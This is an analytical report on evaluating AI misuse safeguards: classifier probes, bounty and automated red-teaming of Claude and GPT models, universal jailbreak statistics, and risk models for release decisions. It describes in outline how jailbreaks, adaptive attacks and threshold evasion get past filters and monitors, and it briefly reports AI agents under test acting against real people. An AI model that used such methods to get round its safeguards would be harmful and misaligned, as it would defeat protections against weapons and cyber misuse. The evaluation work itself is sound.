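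Training the probe is harder than running it, because each training example has a single label for the whole exchange. An exchange that turns harmful in its last paragraph may begin like a harmless one. If the probe were trained to give every token of the harmful exchange a high score, it would learn to give high scores to harmless beginnings too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error in proportion to e^z, so that training concentrates on the tokens that already look harmful. A token with z = 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with z = −3. They also average z over 16 neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger the alarm.

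When the probe escalates an exchange, the system combines both scores before they are turned into probabilities:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose the probe's score is 2, equivalent to an 88% probability of harm, and the larger classifier's is −3, equivalent to 5%. The combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or about 44%. With a blocking threshold of 50%, the answer would go through.

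Combining the probe with the larger classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared several pairs of classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human red-teamers whose attacks were not in the training data. The larger classifier's scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with the small classifier's, and the larger classifier and the probe together had the lowest attack success rate.

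In that comparison, the researchers chose the weights for each pair that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set, then reported the rate on the same set, so the reported rates are somewhat too low. The effect is probably small for the winning pair, since equal weights worked almost as well. The researchers also counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even though the user might already have read something harmful.

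In the production system, the combined score does not help against an attack that keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold, because the exchange never reaches the larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output. But Derya and Sunar evaded JBShield, a different activation monitor, about half of the time when they had access to the model's weights, which Anthropic's attackers lack.

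### Four systems and their red teams

For the second paper, participants received access to a guarded model and eight questions about weapons. Each answer had the same pass mark as in the first programme. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets passing answers to more than five of the eight questions. Payments rose with the number of questions answered, and the maximum was $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the exercise. Participants also reported how long each attack took to develop.

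The table shows the results for the four systems. Compute use is relative to that of the separate filters, and the last column gives the share of real traffic that each system refused.

| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
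| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the production system is the most robust of the four because attackers found the fewest vulnerabilities per query in it. These rates fall from the first system to the last, but Wilson intervals show how uncertain they are.

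| System | Vulnerabilities per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 18.7 | 10.9 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 8.8 | 2.4 to 32.3 |
| Two-stage system | 8.8 | 3.8 to 20.6 |
| Production system | 5.1 | 0.9 to 28.6 |

All four intervals overlap, but that does not rule out a real difference, so it is better to compare the first system directly with the last, the production system. Attackers found 14 vulnerabilities in the two systems together, and the production system received 22% of their combined queries. If both were equally easy to break, the production system would have had at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time. The first system's rate was 3.7 times the production system's, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 160.

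Combining the three newer systems, which all read the request along with the answer, gives stronger evidence. Attackers found eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against these three, and 13 in 695,000 against the separate filters. If the underlying rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the newer systems would occur about 4.5% of the time. This is fair evidence that reading both the request and the answer helps, but it looks stronger than it is because the systems were combined after the results were known.

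A larger test could have settled the matter, for example if attackers had also sent 695,000 queries to the production system and found four vulnerabilities. If the two systems' true rates were equal, a difference that large would occur only about 2% of the time.

There were even fewer universal jailbreaks. Four of the 13 attacks on the separate filters got passing answers to all eight questions, and so did one of the two attacks on the exchange classifier. No attack on the production system did. But because only four attacks succeeded this way against the separate filters, an equally weak production system would still have had none about 37% of the time. For the two-stage system, Cunningham and colleagues report only that no attack got answers to all eight questions as full as an unguarded model's, which is a harder standard for an attacker to meet.

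These calculations also treat the discoveries as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The rates also depend on which queries count. Cunningham and colleagues included only users whose requests the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out people who wanted free access for other purposes. This rule could also exclude queries from an attacker who learned to avoid nearly all refusals.

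They add that the one vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest discovery in any other system. However, the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally strong.

### What changed between the exercises

Besides the filters, the guarded model also changed twice across the exercises, as the table shows. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this had much effect on the comparison between the separate filters and the exchange classifier, because the first paper had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. But a more capable model might be better at following requests disguised in complicated ways, which would help the attacker.

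Before testing the two-stage and production systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions. Some questions in the first programme were far harder than others, so the new questions alone could have changed the number of attacks that passed more than five questions. Anthropic also gave participants the old questions and their rubrics to practise on, which probably made attackers more effective and made the newer systems look weaker.

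It also raised the maximum payment to $35,000, with more than before for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. Participants received a 5% bonus for each additional answer with at least 75% of the unguarded model's detail. The new payments gave people a reason to keep improving a good attack, but also less reason to report a partial one. The published totals don't show which effect was larger.

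A cleaner comparison would randomly assign participants to the old or new filter, with the same model, questions and payments. Anthropic didn't need this comparison to decide whether to adopt the production system, because the cost savings were so large. But without it, the lower rate of vulnerabilities cannot be attributed to the filter alone.

### A month of real traffic

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ran the production system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal. The larger classifier therefore cleared more than 99% of what the probe sent it.

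Anthropic describes the production system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. That figure uses the 0.38-point increase in refusals from the first paper, which amounted to about 19 of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. In the second paper's own comparison, the separate filters refused 0.073% of traffic, so the production system refused about a third less. It refused slightly more than the exchange classifier or the two-stage system did. Its clearest advantage over those two is that it needs less computation, which Anthropic puts at about 1% extra when the system guards Claude Opus 4.

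Neither the traffic data nor the red-teaming can show how many harmful exchanges the system missed in real use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to look for misses, which is to prompt Claude, after it answers, to judge whether the conversation was harmful. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of those the classifier had marked as high priority.

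A 1% false positive rate would be far too high for blocking answers, but it can be acceptable for choosing which conversations to investigate. Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not detected. But they measured its accuracy against another classifier, so the figures don't include harmful conversations that both missed.

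### Time, money and skill

A red-team result depends on the participants' skill as well as on the filter. In the test of the production system, participants found one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours, about one person's working year. Because they found only one, the 95% interval is wide, and the true rate could be as high as one vulnerability per 310 hours. At that rate, a team of eight people with similar skills would find one in about a week.

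The first bounty programme paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or about $20 an hour on average. The public challenge paid about $15 an hour. Most participants earned far less than the average, since a few people won most or all of the money. A top prize of $35,000 can attract skilled people, but those who expect to earn nothing for weeks of work may give up early. Someone who finds an excellent jailbreak might also keep or sell it instead of reporting it.

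Payment rules also affect when people stop looking for attacks. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they paid as soon as an answer had half of the unguarded model's detail, which gave participants little reason to look for stronger attacks. The rule also encouraged some participants to exploit the grader.

Attackers' skill made the clearest difference in the test of the two-stage system, where experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks that its participants had missed. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote but do not say who the experts were or how many hours they needed. They report no similar expert test of the production system, so its clean record may be partly due to less skilled attackers.

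The first programme selected participants for their ethics as well as their skill. Claude 3 Opus scored applicants' answers to open questions. Screening for ethics is a sensible precaution when people are trying to extract weapons advice, but it means that the participants were not a sample of likely attackers. Anthropic says in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it may need to stop attackers more sophisticated than its current methods, including the bounty programme, can simulate.

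Human attackers have found problems that a fixed test would have missed, including flaws in both the grading and the filters. Their attacks with code words led Anthropic to redesign the whole system. Cunningham and colleagues recommend regular human red-teaming alongside automated tests.

### Automated attackers in 2026

In February 2026, soon after the second paper, the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack that needs no access to the model's weights or activations. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that the attack produced universal jailbreaks against the Constitutional Classifiers, which most bounty participants had failed to do. It used 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as people had sent to the production system, and cost $330, less than 1% of the top bounty.

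Zhu and colleagues later got the same attack past Anthropic's filters on models including Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their result weakens the claim in Anthropic's announcement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the new system. The claim was accurate for the red-teamers it described, but they had not tried this kind of search. A company that monitors accounts might notice someone sending hundreds of thousands of suspicious queries, so the filter does not have to stop such an attack by itself.

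In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated attacker that could match or exceed everything its hundreds of bounty participants could find against its chemical and biological weapons classifiers. It declared the goal complete in October, after comparing the automated attacker with the bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

The attacker, Anvil, is based on Claude. It found a more severe jailbreak than people had in 23 of 24 comparisons on biological weapons and matched them in the other, according to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026). In one of the bounties, people worked a total of 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Anvil found its vulnerabilities within 48 hours, according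 to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026).

Anvil was also effective outside biology. 智东西 reports that Anvil broke the safeguards in 24 combinations of cyber task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. In another test, it needed 435 requests to find a first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, compared with about 102,200 for human experts.

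People found a severe answer to one question in seven weeks, and a program did better in two days, so the earlier bounty figures mostly measure how hard the search is for people. Anthropic built both the filters and Anvil and ran the comparison itself, so an outside attacker with the same tools might do less well. But capable models are widely available, and attackers can build similar programs.

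Attackers who only combine known techniques may still fail. Timm and colleagues combined such techniques both at random and with expert guidance, and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Fable 5. A developer could therefore see a clean result from one test and severe failures from another in the same year, depending on whether the attackers searched for new methods.

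## Outside tests of deployed models

Anthropic ran the bounty programmes on its own filters, so it chose the attackers, the questions and the rules for success. Outside organisations can make those choices themselves and run the same test on several companies' services. Their best-known results seem to conflict. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models and found no universal jailbreaks in two of them.

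### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI attacked the models through their companies' APIs, with whatever filters each company had in place. Timm and colleagues built the attacks from 67 techniques, most of them adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three of these can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example inside a piece of fiction. Another 21 add an element such as a persona to the attack, 17 disguise the text, and six are follow-up messages.

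A program combined the techniques at random into 1,000 attacks. An experienced red-teamer put together 500 more, using the techniques that tend to work but without tailoring them to any one model. All 1,500 were static, so even the follow-up messages were the same whatever the model had answered.

The attacks had 360 goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. In half of them, the attacker asks for technical information that has little legitimate use, and in the other half, the attacker openly states a harmful aim. Outside experts reviewed the technical half. They disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives goals, because industry uses similar procedures.

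Running every attack on every goal would have taken 540,000 exchanges per model, so Timm and colleagues tested in three rounds:

1. They tried each attack on eight goals per domain and kept it for the domains where it worked on at least half.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 other goals in the same domain, again keeping those that worked on at least half.
3. They ran the rest on all 72 goals and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on 75%.

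The table counts each attack once, even if it was universal in several domains.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The red-teamer's experience raised the share of attacks that were universal from 6% to 77% for Grok 4.5 and from 2% to 46% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Random search therefore greatly understates how vulnerable these two models are to an experienced attacker.

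Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models. Expert guidance had found ten in biology for the older Grok 4.3 but found none for Grok 4.5. In the other domains, Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3, or worse. Two older models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also withstood all 1,500 attacks.

### How far to trust the grader

The automated grader matched human labels on 89% of 600 answers, but it missed 23.6% of the successful attacks, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low.

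For the two strongest companies, nobody knows how often the grader misses a successful attack. The 600 answers included 200 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first labellers found five successes among these, all on GPT-5.5, and the grader had missed all five. Other reviewers then rechecked the answers without seeing those labels and decided that none of the five was a success, which left no successes to test the grader on.

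The reviewers relabelled only the 84 answers where the grader and the first labellers had disagreed. This could lower the grader's measured error rates but not raise them. Before the review, the grader had appeared to miss 28.5% of successes.

These errors could hide a few universal jailbreaks in the stronger models, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap between none and several hundred.

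### What a universal jailbreak costs

Timm and colleagues calculated the figures of $58 and $278 by dividing what they had spent on random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This implies that they spent about $3,650 attacking Grok 4.5 and $5,000 attacking Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and many of the 63 that worked on Grok may be near copies of each other. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for an attacker who tries combinations in random order and stops at the first good one. This attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it unless at least four succeed. A combination that passes is tested 95 more times, for a total of 103, the sample size needed to tell an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% chance of accepting the weaker one and a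 20% chance of rejecting the stronger.

The expected cost is

c × (8 + 95s) × (N / W) × r.

Here c is the average price of a query, and s is the share of combinations that survive the first eight tests. N is the number of combinations in the experiment, and W is the number expected to pass both stages, so N / W is the average number an attacker has to try. The last factor, r, is 1 if the successful combinations are all different and rises as they become more alike.

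Suppose a query costs two cents, 10% of combinations survive the first stage, and 20 in 1,000 pass both. Each combination then takes 17.5 queries on average, or 35 cents. The attacker tries 50 combinations, which costs $17.50. If r is 3, the estimate rises to $52.50.

The correction for similarity is debatable, because someone who draws attacks at random from the same pool will hit one of 20 near copies just as quickly as one of 20 distinct attacks. The correction makes more sense if attackers have different tools, since some might lack the one technique that the copies share.

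For this attacker, a universal jailbreak outside biology cost between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skipped the first stage and ran all 103 tests on every combination would pay between $719 and $954 for Grok and up to $6,200 for Gemini. When Timm and colleagues varied the other settings, the costs changed but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

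The technical results do not support the claim in FAR.AI's public announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, that the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 drew out harmful information in every domain. An attack counted if it was universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal attack on Grok 4.5 in biology.

### Where the $14,200 comes from

When no combination works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace W with about 3, the largest expected number of successes compatible with finding none at 95% confidence. An attacker would then need to try at least 1,000 / 3, or about 334, combinations on average. At $14,200, that is about $43 per combination.

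This is a lower bound on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. If three combinations in 1,000 worked, one attacker in ten would find a universal jailbreak within 35 attempts, for about $1,500.

The amount is also very approximate. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 in every domain and for Grok 4.5 in biology, although the formula includes each model's price per query. The figure is also the same whether or not the attacker uses the cheap first stage.

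Most importantly, the bound applies only to people who draw static combinations from this pool. The calculation treats each attempt as an independent random draw. An attacker who changes the next prompt in response to a refusal is not drawing at random, so the success rate of random draws does not limit how quickly that attacker can succeed. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which learns from a filter's decisions, produced a universal jailbreak against an earlier set of Anthropic's filters for $330.

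Timm and colleagues left such attacks out because a separate search against every model would have been too expensive for a test of this size. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop improving. The omission therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested Anthropic's models against attacks that only disguise the text and attacks that adapt. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, using 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. In the first version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the models stopped nearly all the attacks that only disguised the text, and most of the successful attacks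 were adaptive. These attacks succeeded on individual requests and were not universal jailbreaks.

### What AISI found

AISI's red-teamers are specialists who can develop a new attack when the known ones fail. For the Trends Report, which covers models released up to October 2025, they looked for universal jailbreaks that got a system to give forbidden information roughly as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would. They found one in every system they tested.

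In one test on biological misuse, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a weakness that was already public. In another, on a system released six months later, the attack took more than seven hours and required a new kind of jailbreak. AISI describes this as a 40-fold increase in effort and credits extra layers of defence, such as real-time monitoring and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

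The increase is based on one jailbreak for each of two systems. If search times vary like the waiting times between random events, the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from about 1 to about 1,600. So the second system was probably harder to break, but how much harder is very uncertain. The ten minutes also exclude the work of discovering the public weakness.

AISI found progress uneven. Some recent systems still fell to simple, widely known jailbreaks, and attackers could get answers to most requests outside biology much more easily. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public contest for attackers, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them.

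AISI has since broken the safeguards of newer systems. Its experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

The next model, GPT-5.6, did no better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* states that AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round of testing, often within hours. Some worked on long agentic tasks without appearing to make the model less capable. OpenAI had used over 700,000 GPU-hours on its own automated search for universal jailbreaks. It worked to fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

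### Two results for the same model

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 appear in both organisations' tests, which makes the apparent conflict easier to explain.

| Tester and date | Model | Attackers | Effort | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Experts developing new attacks | Six hours | Found in cyber |
| FAR.AI, week of 29 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Static combinations | 1,500 attacks | None |
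| AISI, before launch | GPT-5.6 | Experts with inside information | Often hours | Found in cyber in every round |
| FAR.AI, week of 13 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Static combinations | 1,500 attacks | None |

The main difference is that AISI's attackers were experts who could study each failure and try something new, while FAR.AI's attacker was a program that could not. For GPT-5.6, AISI also saw the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, the written reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and the filters' decisions as they happened. OpenAI points out that real attackers have none of this. The access probably saved AISI a good deal of time, so an equally skilled outsider might have needed much longer than a few hours.

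FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol after OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks AISI reported, so the two teams did not attack exactly the same system. AISI's statement that it had broken every system dates from 2025, before any of the four leaderboard models in the first table had been tested.

The results are therefore compatible. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's large, cheap search through known techniques, while AISI's skilled testers, who had privileged access, repeatedly got past GPT-5.6's safeguards before its release. A criminal who copies attacks from a forum resembles FAR.AI's attacker more closely, and a well-funded group resembles AISI's.

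There is less evidence for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak for the model by 30 June. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it soon after launch, but Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. Such disputes are hard to settle without an agreed definition of a successful jailbreak.

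A model that withstands jailbreaks can still answer questions it should refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a test of how well the model's safeguards separate dangerous biology questions from harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 99% of the safe questions but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, while the best models refused over 90%. The answers it gave varied considerably in risk. FAR.AI chose technical goals with little legitimate use, so its test would not show how a company had decided to handle questions with both good and bad uses.

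### Models released in autumn 2026

Outside evidence on newer models is scarce. On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the White House had reportedly asked both companies not to share these models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. AISI had also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations because AI agents under test had taken action against real people, an incident it reported in August. It resumed most evaluation work around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

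AISI's list of red-team posts up to 23 November includes a study of how GPT-6 Astra behaves in simulations, but no jailbreak test of a model released that autumn.

OpenAI and companies it engaged ran the published jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra, which was released on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red teams found no jailbreak that both got past OpenAI's rules and left the model able to do the forbidden work. OpenAI's own attackers, who could read the model's private reasoning, did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

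### Which layer stopped the attack

An outside tester usually sees only an answer or a refusal, and often cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a filter.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that filters provided much of GPT-5.6 Sol's protection against attacks. The company ran a stored set of attacks on the model without its filters, and the model refused only 6% of those in one biology category and 59% of those on cyber. GPT-6 Astra refused 97% and 92% of the same attacks. Automated attackers had designed the prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the low scores overstate GPT-5.6 Sol's weakness. Still, an outsider who tested the models only with their filters on might have found both secure and missed this difference.

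Developers can find out which layer stops an attack by switching layers off. With blocking off, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 83.0% of a set of cyber tasks under the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, almost the same as the 83.6% it completed with no jailbreak, so the model itself did almost nothing to resist the attack. With blocking on, it completed 10.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak, and 0% after further changes.

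AISI has had similar access. In an earlier collaboration, OpenAI gave it versions of models with some guardrails removed, and also disabled selected protections so that AISI could test the parts separately. FAR.AI's testers worked through the ordinary API.

### Which version the tester attacked

A company can change a live service at any time and keep the same name for it. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June. Three days later, the US government restricted access to it after Amazon researchers reported a way past its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic argued that the method had only got the model to do routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, but it trained a new classifier that blocked the method over 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

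FAR.AI tested it about two weeks later, so its result applies to the service with the new classifier, not the one customers used in June. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless programming requests. The leaderboard ranks models by the cost of breaking them, so a stricter filter can improve a model's position even if it makes the service less useful. Anthropic passes requests that the classifier blocks to Opus 4.8, so a test of "Fable 5" may include answers from another model.

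Two versions of a model can also be available under the same name at once. In August, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT but kept the July version in Codex, its programming tool.

Testing can change how the service responds. OpenAI may move an account into a stricter blocking mode when its monitors detect repeated suspicious requests, and FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts across its tests. If a company tightened blocking during a test, later attacks would face stronger filters than a new customer would, making the model look safer than it was. There is no sign that this happened to FAR.AI, but a tester would find it hard to rule out without the company's help. Repeating a few early attacks at the end of the test would help detect such a change, as well as ordinary updates.

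### If the weights were public

All the models on the leaderboard run on their companies' own computers. Anyone who obtained a model's weights could remove the filters and the trained refusals, and the developer could not fix a weakness in copies other people already had. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

FAR.AI's results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore give almost no indication of how these models would fare if someone stole or published their weights. To estimate that, a tester would need a copy of the weights and permission to retrain the model.

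### Records of real misuse

Tests use invented goals and paid attackers, while cases of real misuse show what people want from a model and whether they act on its answers. Timm and colleagues cite several, including a man who used AI to plan an explosion in Las Vegas, research on how the terrorist group Boko Haram uses AI, and a state's use of models for cyberattacks. Such cases can reveal threats that a test left out. For example, FAR.AI's test goals do not include running an armed group day to day.

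A case of misuse does not necessarily mean that a defence failed. The person may have asked questions that the company permits, or used a model with no filters. An investigator can assess the defence only by reading the conversation and establishing which safeguards were running and whether the answers told the person anything new.

Records of misuse also leave out the attacks that nobody noticed. When OpenAI tested its GPT-5.6 monitors on a deliberately difficult set of examples, they caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber cases. If the same rates applied to real traffic, a company that had found 1,000 harmful cyber exchanges would have missed about 240 others, and one that had found 1,000 harmful biology exchanges would have missed about 55.

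The true number could be higher or lower. Real cases may be easier to spot than the difficult examples in the test. But OpenAI took those examples from its own traffic and investigations or made them up, so they cannot represent a method that none of its staff had thought of. Zhang and colleagues found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which shows that such gaps occur in practice.

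The most successful attackers are also the least likely to appear in a company's records, because a jailbreak that gets past the output filter may well get past the monitor that keeps those records. If the number of recorded cases falls after a company changes its filter, the filter may be stopping more attacks, or the monitor may be missing more of them. A partial check is to collect cases discovered in other ways, such as through police investigations, and count how many the company's monitors had already flagged.

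## How to report an evaluation

AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 and FAR.AI did not. Readers can reconcile these results only because both organisations described their attackers. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

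### Five steps

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, sets out a process for developers:

1. State the requirement. A rule such as "users may not plan cyberattacks with the model" becomes a claim about what the safeguards must prevent. The developer adds which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful answers, some keep attackers off the service, and some keep the others effective over time.
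3. Document the evidence, which can include red-teaming, static tests and automated attacks. Outsiders should either gather some of it or review what the developer has gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks can make an old result obsolete.
5. Judge whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why. UK AISI suggests showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing it, with redactions if necessary.

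UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* explains how a short template turns these recommendations into concrete questions for the developer to answer. For the password thief, a useful requirement might be that someone with an ordinary account, a week to spare and no programming experience cannot get a working program. "The chatbot resists cybercrime" would be a useless requirement because no test result could contradict it.

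The developer should write the requirement before seeing any results. Anthropic's bounty hunters found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries to its production filter, and a company that set its requirement afterwards could call that result a pass or a fail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the safety policies of 12 AI companies and criticised one for not saying what evidence would be enough to show that its safeguards are effective.

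### From attack results to a decision

A developer can follow all five steps and still not know whether 30 hours per jailbreak is long enough. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that developers need thresholds tied to a level of risk. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to set them. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

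The developer gives red-teamers a set of harmful requests that represent the steps towards some large-scale harm. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as an unguarded model's. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards.

Account bans would interrupt red-teaming, so Clymer and colleagues test them separately. The main red team keeps its accounts but learns when it would have lost one, and the developer adds a time penalty to the team's score. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that time for illegal methods the second team could not try.

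The next step is to estimate the expected damage per year:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the guarded assistant. The difference is the risk the assistant adds, and the developer releases the assistant only if the difference is below a threshold.

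The red team's results enter the calculation through p(t). Suppose an attacker needs r requests and makes Q per day. This takes r/Q days on an assistant without safeguards. Evading safeguards adds E(r) days, so the attacker then needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success.

In this invented example, 20 people a year attempt a certain kind of cyberattack, and each success causes $100 million of damage. Each attacker makes two requests per day of work, and the red team needed one extra day to get each request past the safeguards. Work that would take one day with an assistant without safeguards therefore takes three days.

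| Time spent | Share of attackers | Success with no assistant | Success with an unguarded assistant | Success with a guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 90 days | 25% | 0.5% | 6% | 1% |
| 270 days | 5% | 3% | 20% | 6% |
| Weighted average | | 0.345% | 3.2% | 0.69% |

An attacker who spends 90 days against the safeguards has the same 1% chance of success as one who spends 30 days without them. Multiplying the average chance of success by 20 attempts a year and $100 million in damage per success gives expected annual damage of $6.9 million with no assistant, $64 million with an unguarded one and $13.8 million with a guarded one. The guarded assistant adds $6.9 million a year compared with no assistant, so the developer can release it if the threshold is $10 million.

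### How far to trust the inputs

The red team measured only the evasion time. Experts estimated the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience. They also estimated the chances of success, partly from tests of the model's abilities. If there were 29 attempts a year instead of 20, the added damage would be just over $10 million and the decision would change. Probably no one could estimate the number of attempts that precisely, since many failed attempts are never discovered.

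Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can choose them to overstate the risk. For example, they hold the number of attempts fixed, although more people might try if success became easier. They also assume that attackers make the same requests as they would without safeguards, but a real attacker could ask the assistant only the easy questions and look up the rest. Overstating every input has a drawback, because a model that always predicts disaster gives developers no reason to improve their safeguards.

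The attackers in the model are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so a low estimate can't be applied to organised groups. The method is also poorly suited to harms that need only a few requests.

The extrapolation from the red team's curve can matter as much as the experts' guesses. Two red-teamers might each spend ten days on evasion and fulfil ten requests. If one spent a day on each request, the next hundred will take another hundred days, but if the other spent all ten days finding a universal jailbreak, the next hundred will need almost no evasion. In the example, an attacker with 270 days who spent ten of them finding that jailbreak would have 260 left for the attack, and a chance of success close to the 20% for an unguarded model, instead of 6%. Both red-teamers average one day of evasion per request, so reporting only the average would hide this difference.

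A developer should therefore publish the result for a range of inputs. If inputs that experts find plausible lead to different decisions, as they probably would here, the estimate alone is not enough to choose between them. Some comparisons are more reliable. The safeguards in the example remove 88% of the damage that an unguarded assistant would add, regardless of the number of attempts or the damage from each.

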